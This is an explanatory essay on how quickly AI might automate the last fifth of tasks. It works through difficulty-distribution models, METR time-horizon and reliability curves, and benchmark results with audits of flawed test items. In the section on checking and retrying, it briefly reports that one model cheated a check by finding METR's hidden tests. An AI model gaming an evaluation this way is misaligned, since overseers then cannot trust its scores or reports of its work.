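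Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, rejects the paradox. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, he argues that nobody has tested it and that it describes what AI researchers choose to work on. Tasks that are easy for both people and machines attract little research, and so do tasks that look hopeless for both. If researchers leave out those two groups, the tasks they discuss will fit the paradox even if human and machine difficulty are unrelated. He concludes that the paradox can't predict which problems will be hard for AI.

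Even if Erdil is right, his theory predicts only the order in which AI will learn tasks, not the time between them. For example, it implies that AI will learn plumbing after programming, but not whether that will take two more years or forty.

### How long the last fifth takes in a simple model

In Korinek and Suh's model, an AI system can do every task that needs less than a certain amount of computation. This threshold grows by a constant percentage each year, so its logarithm, here called capability, rises at a steady rate. Coverage is the share of tasks whose difficulty, measured on the same scale, is below current capability. How coverage grows therefore depends on how difficulty is distributed across tasks.

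If the difficulty of tasks is spread evenly between a lowest and a highest value, coverage grows by the same number of percentage points every year. Going from 80 to 100 percent then takes a third as long as going from 20 to 80. The last fifth of tasks takes no longer than any other fifth, even though those tasks are the hardest.

If task difficulty follows a logistic distribution, most tasks are of middling difficulty and a few are very easy or very hard. Coverage then follows the same S-shaped curve as success rates in the MIT survey, so capability is the log-odds of coverage. Raising coverage from 20 to 80 percent takes 2.8 units of capability, and raising it from 80 to 99 percent takes 3.2.

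Korinek and Suh also consider a Pareto distribution, which has a long tail of very difficult tasks. The share of tasks remaining then shrinks by a constant percentage each year. In the simplest case, it is e^(−c), where c is capability. Going from 20 to 80 percent coverage divides the remaining share by 4, from 80 to 20 percent, which takes ln 4, or 1.4 units of capability. Going from 80 to 99 percent divides it by 20, from 20 to 1 percent, which takes ln 20, or 3.0 units.

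| Difficulty distribution | Capability needed, 20 to 80 percent | Capability needed, 80 to 99 percent | Second divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0.60 | 0.19 | 0.3 |
| Logistic | 2.77 | 3.21 | 1.2 |
| Pareto | 1.39 | 3.00 | 2.2 |

(Only the ratios are comparable between rows, because each distribution has its own unit.)

With a long tail, the answer also depends heavily on what "steady" growth means. Suppose the easiest task takes one unit of computation. In this Pareto case, AI reaches 20 percent coverage at 1.25 units, 80 percent at 5 units and 99 percent at 100 units. Computation has to grow fourfold to go from 20 to 80 percent, and twentyfold to go from 80 to 99 percent. If it grows by a constant percentage each year, the second stage takes 2.2 times as long as the first. If it grows by a constant amount each year, the second stage takes 25 times as long, because it requires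 95 more units rather than 3.75. The last tasks could therefore need vastly more effort even if they take only about twice as much time.

In their "business as usual" scenario, Korinek and Suh let the share of tasks not yet automated shrink by 1 percent a year. At that rate, the automated share takes 139 years to rise from 20 to 80 percent and another 300 to reach 99 percent. In two other scenarios, difficulty is spread evenly across tasks, and full automation arrives after 20 years or after five. They took those periods from the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2023 that AGI might be 5 to 20 years away, so the dates are assumptions of the model rather than results.

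The popular claim about the last 20 percent best fits their fourth scenario, in which AI automates many tasks quickly but a long tail remains, perhaps for legal or cultural reasons. As an invented example, suppose AI automates 80 percent of tasks at a steady rate over ten years, while the other 20 percent form a tail that shrinks by 1 percent a year. Coverage reaches 80 percent in a little under ten years and 99 percent after about 300 years. A forecaster could not foresee the delay from the first ten years of progress.

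The less extreme distributions are also hard to tell apart in advance. When capability has risen a quarter of the way from the level that covers 20 percent of tasks to the level that covers 80 percent, coverage is 35 percent if task difficulty is spread evenly and 33 percent if it follows a logistic distribution. Halfway, coverage is 50 percent in both cases. Measurements would have to be very accurate to show which curve progress was following. The 2018 survey respondents who gave dates for 50, 90 and 99 percent expected something close to the logistic curve, but their answers only show what they believed.

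One good reason to think the distribution has an upper end is that people do all of these tasks with brains of limited computing power, so none of the tasks can be infinitely difficult. Korinek and Suh use this to justify their scenarios with full automation. But even with a limit, coverage could take a long time to reach 100 percent. If tasks become rarer near the limit, so that the remaining share falls with the cube of the remaining distance, the last fifth takes 1.7 times as long as going from 20 to 80 percent.

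So far, capability has grown steadily. Suppose that going from 20 to 80 percent took six years, and that the pace then starts doubling every two years, perhaps because AI is helping with research.

| Difficulty distribution | 80 to 99 percent at the old pace | 80 to 99 percent at the accelerating pace |
|---|---|---|
| Even | 1.9 years | 1.5 years |
| Logistic | 6.9 years | 3.5 years |
| Pareto, computation growing by a constant percentage | 13 years | 4.9 years |
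| Pareto, computation growing by a constant amount | 152 years | 11.5 years |

Acceleration saves the most time where the tail is longest. In the logistic case and the milder Pareto case, it reverses the conclusion, because going from 80 to 99 percent now takes less time than the six years before it. The last tasks are as difficult as they were, but capability rises faster than difficulty does. The fourth step of the argument is therefore a claim about both the tasks and the pace of AI research.

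If the tail of harder tasks has no end, some tasks remain at any finite level of capability, so accelerating progress doesn't finish the last fraction of a percent. The AI Futures Model avoids this problem only by using a curve that would rise above 100 percent if it weren't capped there.

### The 80/20 and ninety-ninety rules

Two well-known rules of thumb make it sound like a general law that the last part of the work is slow. The older is the 80/20 rule, or Pareto principle, which Joseph Juran, an engineer and management consultant, named in the late 1940s. He had noticed in the 1920s that a few kinds of defect caused most of a factory's quality problems, and later found the same pattern in absenteeism and car accidents. In *The Non-Pareto Principle; Mea Culpa* (1974), Juran admits that he chose the wrong name. The economist Vilfredo Pareto had studied the unequal distribution of wealth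 and never claimed that his models applied to anything else.

The 80/20 rule describes how much different causes contribute to a total, not how long it takes to finish a list. If it applied to human tasks, it might mean that a fifth of them account for most of the wages, but that fifth could be tasks AI can already do or tasks it can't.

The ninety-ninety rule says that the first 90 percent of a program's code takes 90 percent of the development time, and the last 10 percent takes "the other 90 percent". The joke is that the total comes to 180 percent, so the project takes almost twice as long as planned, and half of that time goes on the last tenth of the code. Bentley's *Bumper-Sticker Computer Science*, a magazine column from September 1985, attributes the rule to Tom Cargill of Bell Labs. Bentley printed it as the "Rule of Credibility", but that name didn't stick, according to the *Ninety-Ninety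 Rule* entry in the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang.

Cargill's rule describes the experience of programmers who underestimate how much work is left. The column gives no data for it, and Bentley warns readers to take all the sayings he collected "with a grain of salt". Some contradict each other. One contributor advises doing the hard part of a project first and, in the next entry, the easy part first. Even if the rule held for every software project, AI development is different, because a project has a fixed team working through one design, while AI companies have been adding money, chips and help from AI itself. The rule is only a reason to check whether a forecast has left out unglamorous work.

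### What stands in the way of the remaining tasks

A better way to judge the difficulty of the last fifth of work is to ask why AI systems can't do particular tasks. The reasons vary widely, and some have little to do with capability.

Much work depends on learning on the job. A support specialist at a software company has to learn about each new feature and bug as it appears, and remember which fixes worked. A language model's internal numbers normally stay the same while people use it, so to use on Tuesday what it found out on Monday, it has to read notes that a person or program has kept. The essay *If AGI Means Everything People Do... What is it That People Do?* reports a discussion among people from AI companies, universities and business, who broadly agreed that learning and memory would be among the last barriers to be overcome, and expected this to require significant changes in how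 developers design models. The discussion took place in early 2025 and produced informed opinion but no measurements.

Other tasks depend on context that nobody has written down. In 2025, Epoch AI examined why people still write their own emails when models can write fluent ones. One email asked whether the recipient wanted to discuss a possible job, and a model couldn't answer without knowing whether the person was interested and when they were free. Another followed up a conversation about a project, and the model had no record of what the two people had said. A more intelligent model could guess better, but it would still lack that record. It is easy to give a model access to a calendar, but giving it access to everything colleagues say to one another would mean recording them for much of the day, with obvious problems of privacy and security.

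Tasks are also hard to separate from one another. *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks* gives the example of radiologists, who spend less time analysing images than on other activities, such as talking to patients and doctors. The difficulty of separating tasks is a problem for Korinek and Suh's model, which assumes that all work consists of very small tasks that never change. They break "teach theories of economics" down into planning a lecture, preparing slides, reading students' facial expressions and many other pieces. Epoch AI points out a flaw in such reasoning. Any job consists of actions that take a second, but an AI that could do every one-second task still couldn't do every job, because each action depends on what came before it and it is hard to tell which of thousands of actions caused a bad result.

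Moravec's paradox predicts that visual and physical skill will be an obstacle. Surgeons and car mechanics continually adjust their grip in response to what they see and feel, and there is no collection of touch data comparable to the text on the internet. If Erdil is right that evolution has given people much better algorithms for this, more training on text won't close the gap. The work would need better robots as well as better models.

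Finally, people pay for some services partly because a human provides them. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and mention priests and judges. People may also prefer a human therapist, or want to know that a person sang the song they are listening to. No increase in capability will automate such work, because people prefer a human. The two AI Impacts definitions exclude it from the remaining tasks, while a definition based on the whole payroll would include it.

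The five-step argument assumes a single scale of difficulty, and these obstacles don't all fit neatly on it. Learning on the job and physical skill are difficult in the sense meant here, and better AI should eventually deal with them. Missing context is mostly a matter of access, which employers could grant in a month or refuse for decades. Customers' preference for people may never change, or may disappear once they have tried AI. A forecast that treats all of these obstacles as very high levels of difficulty could be much too early or much too late.

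### One advance may clear many tasks

The main reply to the argument is that the remaining tasks may be hard for the same few reasons. In the simple model, AI learns tasks one after another in order of difficulty. But if a large group of tasks requires the same missing ability, AI could learn them all at about the same time.

Suppose AI can do 80 tasks out of 100. Of the other 20, eight need only the ability to learn on the job, four need only better vision, six need both, and two have obstacles of their own. An advance in learning on the job raises coverage from 80 to 88 percent. A later advance in vision raises it to 98 percent, because AI can then also do the six tasks that need both. Coverage might stay at 80 percent for years and then rise by 18 points in two jumps. A forecaster who estimated a date for each of the 20 remaining tasks would miss this, because progress depends on the number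 of unsolved problems.

There is some evidence that the failures have shared causes. Epoch AI said in 2026 that all the benchmarks "seem to be running into the same bottlenecks". The agents that did office work on OSWorld 2.0 and those that wrote research papers for Kirgis and colleagues both did little to check or correct their own work. Expense claims and machine-learning research have little else in common, so poor judgement about one's own work may be a single problem that affects both.

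The history of language models also supports the reply. Training on large amounts of text improved translation, summarising, programming and much else at once, without separate training for each task. But *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* includes an argument that this is less likely to happen again. AI companies increasingly improve their models with carefully chosen data and practice environments for particular skills. According to the argument, such training may come to generalise further, but the remaining capabilities are more specialised and less related to each other than the earlier ones.

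Both accounts can be partly right. Agents' trouble with checking their work and remembering instructions seems general enough for one advance to help across most office jobs. Transcribing music, which agents in the Remote Labor Index couldn't do, probably needs an ability that helps with little else. If half of the remaining tasks are hard for a few shared reasons and the other half are each hard for a separate reason, the next ten percentage points could come quickly and the last ten slowly. But the general problems may also be the hardest, and a single missing ability that takes twenty years to develop would delay every task that needs it.

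### New tasks

Because the economy keeps producing new tasks, AI systems might go on learning old ones and still never reach the end of the list.

Korinek and Suh reply that new tasks are mostly new combinations of old ones. Writing prompts for language models became a recognised task only recently, but it consists of much older tasks: deciding what one wants, writing it down, reading the result and judging whether to try again. An AI that had learned the basic parts could do new combinations of them straight away. The argument holds only if AI can also combine the parts, which the radiologist example puts in doubt.

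Ansari, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *No Last Mile*, make the opposite case with an economic model of the people who test AI systems, correct them and supply them with examples. In the model, AI capability wears out as software changes, customers ask for new things and companies revise their rules. New families of tasks also keep arriving, and AI is initially bad at them. People therefore always have maintenance to do. In the long run, the share of all labour that goes into it is

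s = γd / (γd + (1 − α)(r + d))

where d is the share of AI capability that wears out each year, γ measures how strongly output depends on that capability, r is the interest rate used to value future output, and 1 − α measures how strongly output depends on ordinary labour. With invented values of 0.2 for d, 0.05 for γ and r, and one third for α, the share is 5.7 percent. Doubling the rate of wear raises it only to 6.3 percent. Ansari and colleagues' own calibration gives 5 to 7 percent.

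The share is above zero whenever capability wears out at all, which is what "no last mile" in the title refers to. This result depends on the model's assumption that only human labour can restore the lost capability. If AI systems learned to test and update other AI systems, the maintenance would continue, but people might have no part in it.

How much new tasks matter depends mainly on how quickly AI learns them. Little's formula gives the average length of a queue as the rate at which items join it multiplied by the average time they spend in it. Suppose that 3 percent of all tasks are new each year. If AI takes two years to learn a new task, about 6 percent of tasks will be waiting at any moment, and the share of tasks AI can do will level off near 94 percent. If it takes two months, the share will level off near 99.5 percent. An AI that could learn on the job as quickly as a new employee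 would remove most of this obstacle too, while one that needed a new round of training for every change would always leave some work to people.

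## How far reliability lags behind ability

AI systems complete many tasks on some attempts and fail on others, so "the last 20 percent" can mean either the fifth of tasks that a system never completes or the fifth of attempts that fail on tasks it usually completes. If a system never completes a fifth of the tasks, a firm can still hand over the rest. But if a fifth of attempts fail on every task, the firm may not be able to hand over any of them unless it can tell which attempts failed.

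A success rate usually combines tasks a model always fails with tasks it fails only some of the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Tasks of that length are close to GPT-5's 50 percent time horizon.

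### The half-life model

The simplest explanation of why success falls as tasks get longer comes from Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in human working time, and that any failure ruins the whole task. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive element. If h is the 50 percent time horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is

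S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent with a 50 percent chance of completing one day's work has a 25 percent chance of completing two days' work. Solving S(t) = p for t gives the horizon for any other success rate p, which is t = h × log₂(1/p).

| Success rate | Horizon as a share of the 50 percent horizon | If the 50 percent horizon is 16 hours |
|---|---|---|
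| 80 percent | 0.32 | 5 hours 9 minutes |
| 90 percent | 0.15 | 2 hours 26 minutes |
| 99 percent | 0.0145 | 14 minutes |
| 99.9 percent | 0.0014 | 83 seconds |

Beyond 99 percent reliability, each additional nine divides the horizon by ten, which is one way to picture what the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy calls the "march of nines".

Ord found that this curve, which has one adjustable number, fits METR's early results about as well as METR's own logistic curve, which has two. He took this as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of steps and that agents are bad at recovering from a mistake in any step.

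### A steeper fall than the model predicts

Claude Mythos Preview has a 50 percent horizon of at least 16 hours, for which the half-life model predicts an 80 percent horizon of about five hours. METR's figure is 3 hours and 6 minutes, so success falls off faster with task length than the model predicts. The same was true of earlier models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) reported 80 percent horizons for them that were four to six times shorter than their 50 percent horizons, while the half-life model predicts about three times.

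Hamilton (2026) replaced the half-life curve with a Weibull curve, which engineers and medical researchers use when the risk of failure changes over time. It can be written as

S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^κ)

where κ (kappa) sets the shape. If κ is 1, this is the half-life model. If κ is below 1, the risk of failure is highest at the start of a task and declines after that. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted that the risk of failure probably isn't constant.

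The two Mythos figures are enough to estimate the shape parameter κ. The 80 percent horizon is 3.1/16, or 0.194, of the 50 percent horizon, while the half-life model gives 0.322. Solving 0.194^κ = 0.322 gives a κ of about 0.69. The half-life model's ratio for the 99 percent horizon is 0.0145, so the estimated 99 percent horizon is 16 hours × 0.0145^(1/0.69), or about two minutes.

| Curve | 80 percent horizon | 99 percent horizon | 99.9 percent horizon |
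|---|---|---|---|
| Half-life, 16 hours | 5 hours 9 minutes | 14 minutes | 83 seconds |
| Logistic, through both Mythos figures | 3 hours 6 minutes | 4 minutes | 16 seconds |
| Weibull, through both Mythos figures | 3 hours 6 minutes | 2 minutes | 4 seconds |

On all of these curves, a model with a 50 percent chance of finishing a task that takes a skilled person two days is 99 percent reliable only on tasks that take a person a few minutes.

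These estimates are too uncertain to trust to the minute. The 16-hour figure is a lower bound, and METR's estimates are often uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR (2026) gave a 50 percent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The next table keeps Mythos's 80 percent horizon at 3 hours 6 minutes and varies only the 50 percent horizon.

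| 50 percent horizon | κ | 99 percent horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 1.20 | 14 minutes |
| 16 hours | 0.69 | 2 minutes |
| 32 hours | 0.49 | 19 seconds |

If the 80 percent point stays fixed, better results on long tasks imply a shorter 99 percent horizon, because they flatten the curve and a flatter curve implies more failures on short tasks. It seems unlikely that a model gets worse at two-minute tasks because it is better at four-day ones, which is a reason to distrust the curve this far from the data.

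The calculation is also somewhat circular. METR reads both horizons from one logistic curve, and a few failures on very easy tasks can flatten that whole curve. In a March note, METR (2026) tested this by changing Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, and its 80 percent horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours. The ratio between them fell from about ten to a little over four, much closer to the half-life model's three. Much of the apparent unreliability on tasks of an hour or more therefore came from failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes. But the model did fail some of those short tasks, and a 99 percent standard allows very few such failures.

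The data don't show which curve is right. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fitted better for seven models and the logistic curve for another seven. Ord notes that the fitted Weibull curve gives a 99 percent horizon only a twentieth as long as the fitted logistic curve, and calls such horizons "deeply uncertain". According to METR, measuring them would take about 300 very different tasks in each band of task lengths, and its whole suite has only about 230. The measurement would also require that far fewer than 1 percent of the tasks be faulty. If 2 percent were impossible to pass, no model could score above 98 percent, and every model's 99 percent horizon would come out as zero.

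### Does an agent get safer as it goes?

A κ below 1 may mean that an agent that gets through the first hour of a task is less likely to fail in the second. Hamilton read it that way and found it reassuring. The same curve also appears if the risk of failure stays constant within each task but some tasks are riskier than others.

Suppose an agent has a half-life of two hours on half of all tasks and 32 hours on the other half. On four-hour tasks, it succeeds at 25 percent of the riskier ones and 92 percent of the safer ones, for an average of 58 percent. On eight-hour tasks, the average is 45 percent. If all tasks had the same constant risk, doubling their length would square the success rate, reducing it from 58 percent to 34 percent. The average falls more slowly here because most of the successes on longer tasks come from the safer ones.

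Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his first paper. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that even a perfectly accurate curve of success against task length can't rule it out. Repeated runs of the same task are more informative, because they show how much the results depend on the task and how much on luck. In METR's repeated runs, Zhao found no clear evidence for any model that the risk of failure declines within a task. For the five strongest models in METR's older data, the runs suggested that the risk rises. That result depends on assumptions Zhao can't check, and in the newer data it also depends on how METR obtained the human times.

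A more direct test is to give a model the same kind of task at several lengths. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports 10,664 such attempts and compares three formulas for the decline in success. It finds that in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, success fell by a constant factor for each added unit of length, as the half-life model predicts. In the other eight, success stayed nearly perfect up to some length and then dropped. The kind of task mattered almost as much as the model.

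So the half-life model may be roughly right for each kind of task but wrong for a mixture of them. If so, an employer that learned which tasks were safe could delegate much longer ones than the average suggests. In the invented example, the 99 percent horizon is about three minutes for all tasks together but 28 minutes for the safe kind alone.

### How long 99 percent would take

METR (2026) measured a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023. With the Weibull curve, Mythos's 99 percent horizon has to grow about 460-fold, or 8.8 doublings, to reach 16 hours. If every horizon doubles roughly that fast, once every four months, this would take 35 months.

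| Success rate on 16-hour tasks | Half-life | Logistic | Weibull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 percent | 7 months | 9 months | 9 months |
| 99 percent | 24 months | 31 months | 35 months |
| 99.9 percent | 38 months | 47 months | 55 months |

If the delay between 50 and 99 percent reliability is counted from March 2026, when METR tested Mythos, a model would do two-day software tasks with 99 percent reliability between spring 2028 and early 2029. Ord originally estimated this delay at about four years because he used METR's older doubling time of seven months.

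The same arithmetic applies to the claim about the last fifth, if that means a fifth of attempts. For tasks of a fixed length, going from 20 to 80 percent success takes 2.85 doublings in the half-life model, and going from 80 to 99 percent takes 4.5, so the second stage takes 1.6 times as long. Changing κ multiplies the length of both stages by the same factor, which leaves the ratio unchanged. With the Weibull curve for Mythos, the stages last about 16 and 26 months at the recent pace. Eliminating the last failures therefore takes a disproportionate amount of time, but only a couple of years.

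All of this assumes that the curve keeps its shape as models improve, so that the 99 percent horizon grows as fast as the 50 percent one. Some evidence supports this. Kwa and colleagues found doubling times of 207 days for the 50 percent horizon and 204 days for the 80 percent horizon, and Hamilton found no relationship between κ and model size. But nobody has measured how fast the 99 percent horizon grows.

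Some doublings of the time horizon may also be easier than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks, while difficulty rises steadily with length outside that range. If the 99 percent horizon is now about two minutes, its next four doublings, to about 30 minutes, could come unusually quickly.

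The dates also apply only to work like METR's test tasks. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer by sight. If horizons double every four months, closing that gap would take another 21 to 27 months.

### How often people succeed

Ninety-nine percent is a high standard for people too. Kwa and colleagues hired professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks while being timed. The professionals succeeded in 95 percent of attempts (236 of 249) at the shortest tasks, which take up to 30 seconds, and in 51 percent (286 of 558) at the longer ones.

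Ord estimated from METR's graph that the human 50 percent horizon is about an hour and a half. That is less than a tenth of the figure for Mythos, but it doesn't show that Mythos is ten times as capable as a professional. METR bases a task's length only on the times of people who completed it, and it reports that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. The people tested also lacked the background knowledge that someone doing the same work in a job would have.

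Human success falls more slowly as tasks get longer. At around 12 hours, people still succeeded more than 20 percent of the time, whereas a constant risk of failure would have predicted about 6 percent. This slower decline may mean people are better at noticing and fixing their mistakes. It could also come from averaging people of different ability, just as averaging easy and hard tasks flattens the curve for AI.

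The people in these tests could not reach very high success rates. Combining the hour and a half with Hamilton's κ of 0.37 gives a human 99 percent horizon of less than a tenth of a second. That number is meaningless as a measure of skill, but it is that low because people failed one in twenty of even the shortest tasks. People do better outside such tests. METR cites research that puts human failure on trivial tasks at between 1 in 200 and 1 in 100. Work that has to be more reliable than this presumably becomes so because people check it and can correct mistakes, which AI systems can sometimes do too.

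### Correcting, retrying and checking

An agent can become more reliable by repairing its mistakes, even if it makes just as many. In the half-life model, repairing nine out of ten mistakes cuts the failure rate to a tenth, so every horizon becomes ten times longer. That equals 3.3 doublings, or 13 months of progress at the recent pace.

Models appear to have improved at this. Kwa and colleagues read a sample of failed attempts by a late-2023 version of GPT-4 and by o1, from 2024. In 12 of its 31 failures, GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work, while o1 did so in only 2 of 32. But o1 gave up too early in 16 cases, compared with 8 for GPT-4. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because o1 completed more tasks and its remaining failures were on harder ones. The OSWorld 2.0 agents still did little to correct their mistakes, so agents probably have a lot of room to improve.

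Repeated attempts at a task are far from independent, so trying again helps less than it would if they were. If attempts were independent and each succeeded 80 percent of the time, at least one of two would succeed 96 percent of the time, and at least one of three 99.2 percent. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83 percent of METR's sets of repeated runs were all passes or all failures, while a statistical model based on task length alone predicted about 60 percent.

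If GPT-5 succeeds half the time on the third of tasks where its results were mixed, one attempt succeeds on 50 percent of all the tasks. Three tries would raise this to 62.5 percent. No number of tries could take it above 67 percent, because retrying can fix failures caused by bad luck but the model can't do the remaining third of the tasks. Treating every attempt at every task as an independent 50 percent chance would overestimate the success rate after three tries, putting it at 87.5 percent.

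Agreement between runs also has a benefit, because a model that has passed a task once is more likely to pass it again. Zhao cites an analysis in which requiring all four runs to succeed shortened the 50 percent horizon by a factor of about 2.3. If the runs had been independent and the risk of failure constant throughout the task, the factor would have been four.

Retrying also requires a way to recognise a good result. Suppose an agent succeeds 80 percent of the time, and a check passes all the good results and catches 90 percent of the bad ones. Of every 100 results, 80 good ones and two bad ones pass, so 97.6 percent of the accepted results are good. To reach 99 percent, the check must catch 96 percent of the bad results. For a program with thorough tests or a mathematical proof in a formal language, a computer can run the check cheaply and as often as necessary. But the check doesn't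 work if the agent can cheat it, as GPT-5.6 Sol did when it found METR's hidden tests.

Other work gives an agent only one attempt. The agent can redraft a letter to a client many times, but it can't unsend it, and a failed negotiation changes what the other side will accept next time. In some jobs the result takes months to appear. METR thinks that some tasks where mistakes are serious and hard to detect are worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98 percent of the time. For tasks in between, a person can check the result, though this takes time. METR also warns that halving how often a person has to step in won't halve that person's work, because a more capable agent will probably fail in more complicated ways.

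## How the last fifth went on AI benchmarks and in self-driving cars

AI systems have passed 80 percent on several benchmarks, and cars without a human driver have carried paying passengers since 2020, so there is some evidence about how long the last fifth takes. Progress slowed near the top of one benchmark and sped up near the top of another. Engineers still haven't finished the self-driving car, forty years after an early demonstration.

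### Three benchmarks

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples of coloured grids. FrontierMath Tier 4 began as 50 research-level mathematics problems, some of which could take an expert weeks. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real problems from open-source software projects, and automatic tests check whether a model has fixed them.

| Benchmark | Date | Best score (percent) | Log-odds |
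|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | 3.0 | −3.5 |
| | December 2025 | 37.6 | −0.5 |
| | February 2026 | 72.9, then 84.6 | 1.0, then 1.7 |
| | July 2026 | 92.5 | 2.5 |
| | September 2026 | 95.0 | 2.9 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, original set | July 2025 | About 5 | −2.9 |
| | May 2026 | 48 | −0.1 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, corrected set | June 2026 | About 88 | 2.0 |
| | September 2026 | 97.6 | 3.7 |
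| SWE-bench Verified | August 2025 | 74.9 | 1.1 |
| | February 2026 | 80.9 | 1.4 |

Some of these figures are more reliable than others. The December score on ARC-AGI-2 is the best that ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, had verified for a commercial model, while the September score comes from OpenAI's own table. The June score on FrontierMath comes from a company blog, Digital Applied (2026).

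The next table gives the pace of each stretch, in percentage points and in log-odds.

| Stretch | Months | Points per month | Log-odds per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2, 3.0 to 84.6 percent | 9 | 9.1 | 0.58 |
| ARC-AGI-2, 84.6 to 95.0 percent | 7 | 1.5 | 0.18 |
| FrontierMath, original set, 5 to 48 percent | 10 | 4.3 | 0.29 |
| FrontierMath, corrected set, 88 to 97.6 percent | 3 | 3.2 | 0.57 |
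| SWE-bench Verified, 74.9 to 80.9 percent | 6 | 1.0 | 0.06 |

Results on ARC-AGI-2 support the popular claim. The best score took nine months to rise from 3 to about 85 percent, and seven more to gain the next ten points. Progress slowed sixfold in percentage points and threefold in log-odds, so the slowdown isn't only an effect of the percentage scale. Faulty puzzles probably don't explain it either. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that between two and ten members of the public tried each puzzle, and at least two solved it without training. The last puzzles seem to be harder for the models, though developers may also have put less effort into the test once it was nearly finished.

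FrontierMath seems to show the opposite, but Epoch AI changed the test halfway through. In June it corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed seven, according to the changelog of *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). If all 19 errors had blocked a right answer, a model that scored 48 percent on the original set had solved 24 of the 31 sound problems, or 77 percent. Much of the jump from 48 to 88 percent may therefore have come from the corrections. The rise from 88 to 97.6 percent was entirely on the corrected set and twice as fast in log-odds as the earlier one, but the test is so small that this was a drop from about five failures to one.

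When GPT-5 was a leading model, Epoch AI estimated that the models of the day could solve less than 70 percent of FrontierMath, however many times they tried. In 32 runs, GPT-5 solved only one problem that no other recorded run had solved. By June 2026 the best models scored about 87 percent on the easier tiers, according to Digital Applied, although again on the corrected set. Epoch AI may well have been right about GPT-5, but its estimate was no guide to how well the next few models would do.

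The best scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, are still well below 80 percent, so it can't yet show whether the last fifth is harder.

### When the last questions are broken

SWE-bench Verified looks like the clearest case of a slow finish, since its best score rose by only six points in half a year. OpenAI, which published the benchmark in 2024, wanted to know whether the models or the questions explained the slowdown. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4 percent).

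In about 49 of these, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One test required a function called "get_annotation", a name the problem description never mentions, so a working fix under any other name failed. In about 26 others, the tests checked for extra features. In one case, a programmer had fixed three bugs in a single change, and the benchmark described only one of them to the model but tested for all three.

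Those 82 problems are 16.4 percent of the set. If no model could pass them, the highest possible score would be 83.6 percent, and a rise from 74.9 to 80.9 percent would mean that the best models had gone from solving 90 percent of the sound problems to solving 97 percent. That is a gain of about 0.21 log-odds a month instead of 0.06, slightly faster than the last stretch of ARC-AGI-2. Most of the problems that seemed hardest for the models may have had bad tests.

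The correction is too generous, because models passed some of the flawed tests. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, the model recalled the exact parameter that the hidden tests required, which came from a later version of the software. OpenAI then got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce original fixes or wording from the problems, so all three had evidently seen some of the answers in training. If the model that scored 80.9 percent also passed 31 of the flawed problems, it solved only about 89 percent of the sound ones. Scores above 83.6 percent on this benchmark are hard to interpret, because a model can reach them only by passing tests that reject many correct solutions.

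OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement and later audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. FrontierMath had errors in 42 percent of its problems across all tiers. With error rates like these, a score that levels off at 70 or 80 percent is weak evidence that the remaining tasks are hard.

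### Why a test can be easier to finish than a job

Benchmarks can also make the last fifth look too easy. Their designers usually write questions of one kind, in one format, with answers that a computer can mark. Such questions tend to need similar abilities, so one better model can solve many of them at once. Developers can also train models on similar problems with automatic marking. In the simple model of difficulty, the tasks in a benchmark are bunched more closely together than those in a job.

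Marking only the answer also lets a model skip part of the work. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that models solved two problems by the mathematician Jay Pantone with valid numerical shortcuts that he hadn't intended. Another problem writer thought models got his problem wrong because they made a plausible assumption and never tried to prove it. When he met the problem in his own research, he had to try to prove the assumption, and so discovered that the truth was more subtle.

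*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes a successor to the test that gives some idea of how much mathematics the original leaves out. It consists of 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. An AI system has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step, on a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra, the model that scored 97.6 percent on Tier 4, solved two of the 68, or 3 percent. The comparison is a little unfair to the model, because the list excludes any problem that AI had already solved, and Bloom chose the 68 from 652 partly for their difficulty. Still, how close AI seems to be to finishing mathematics depends on which problems are in the test.

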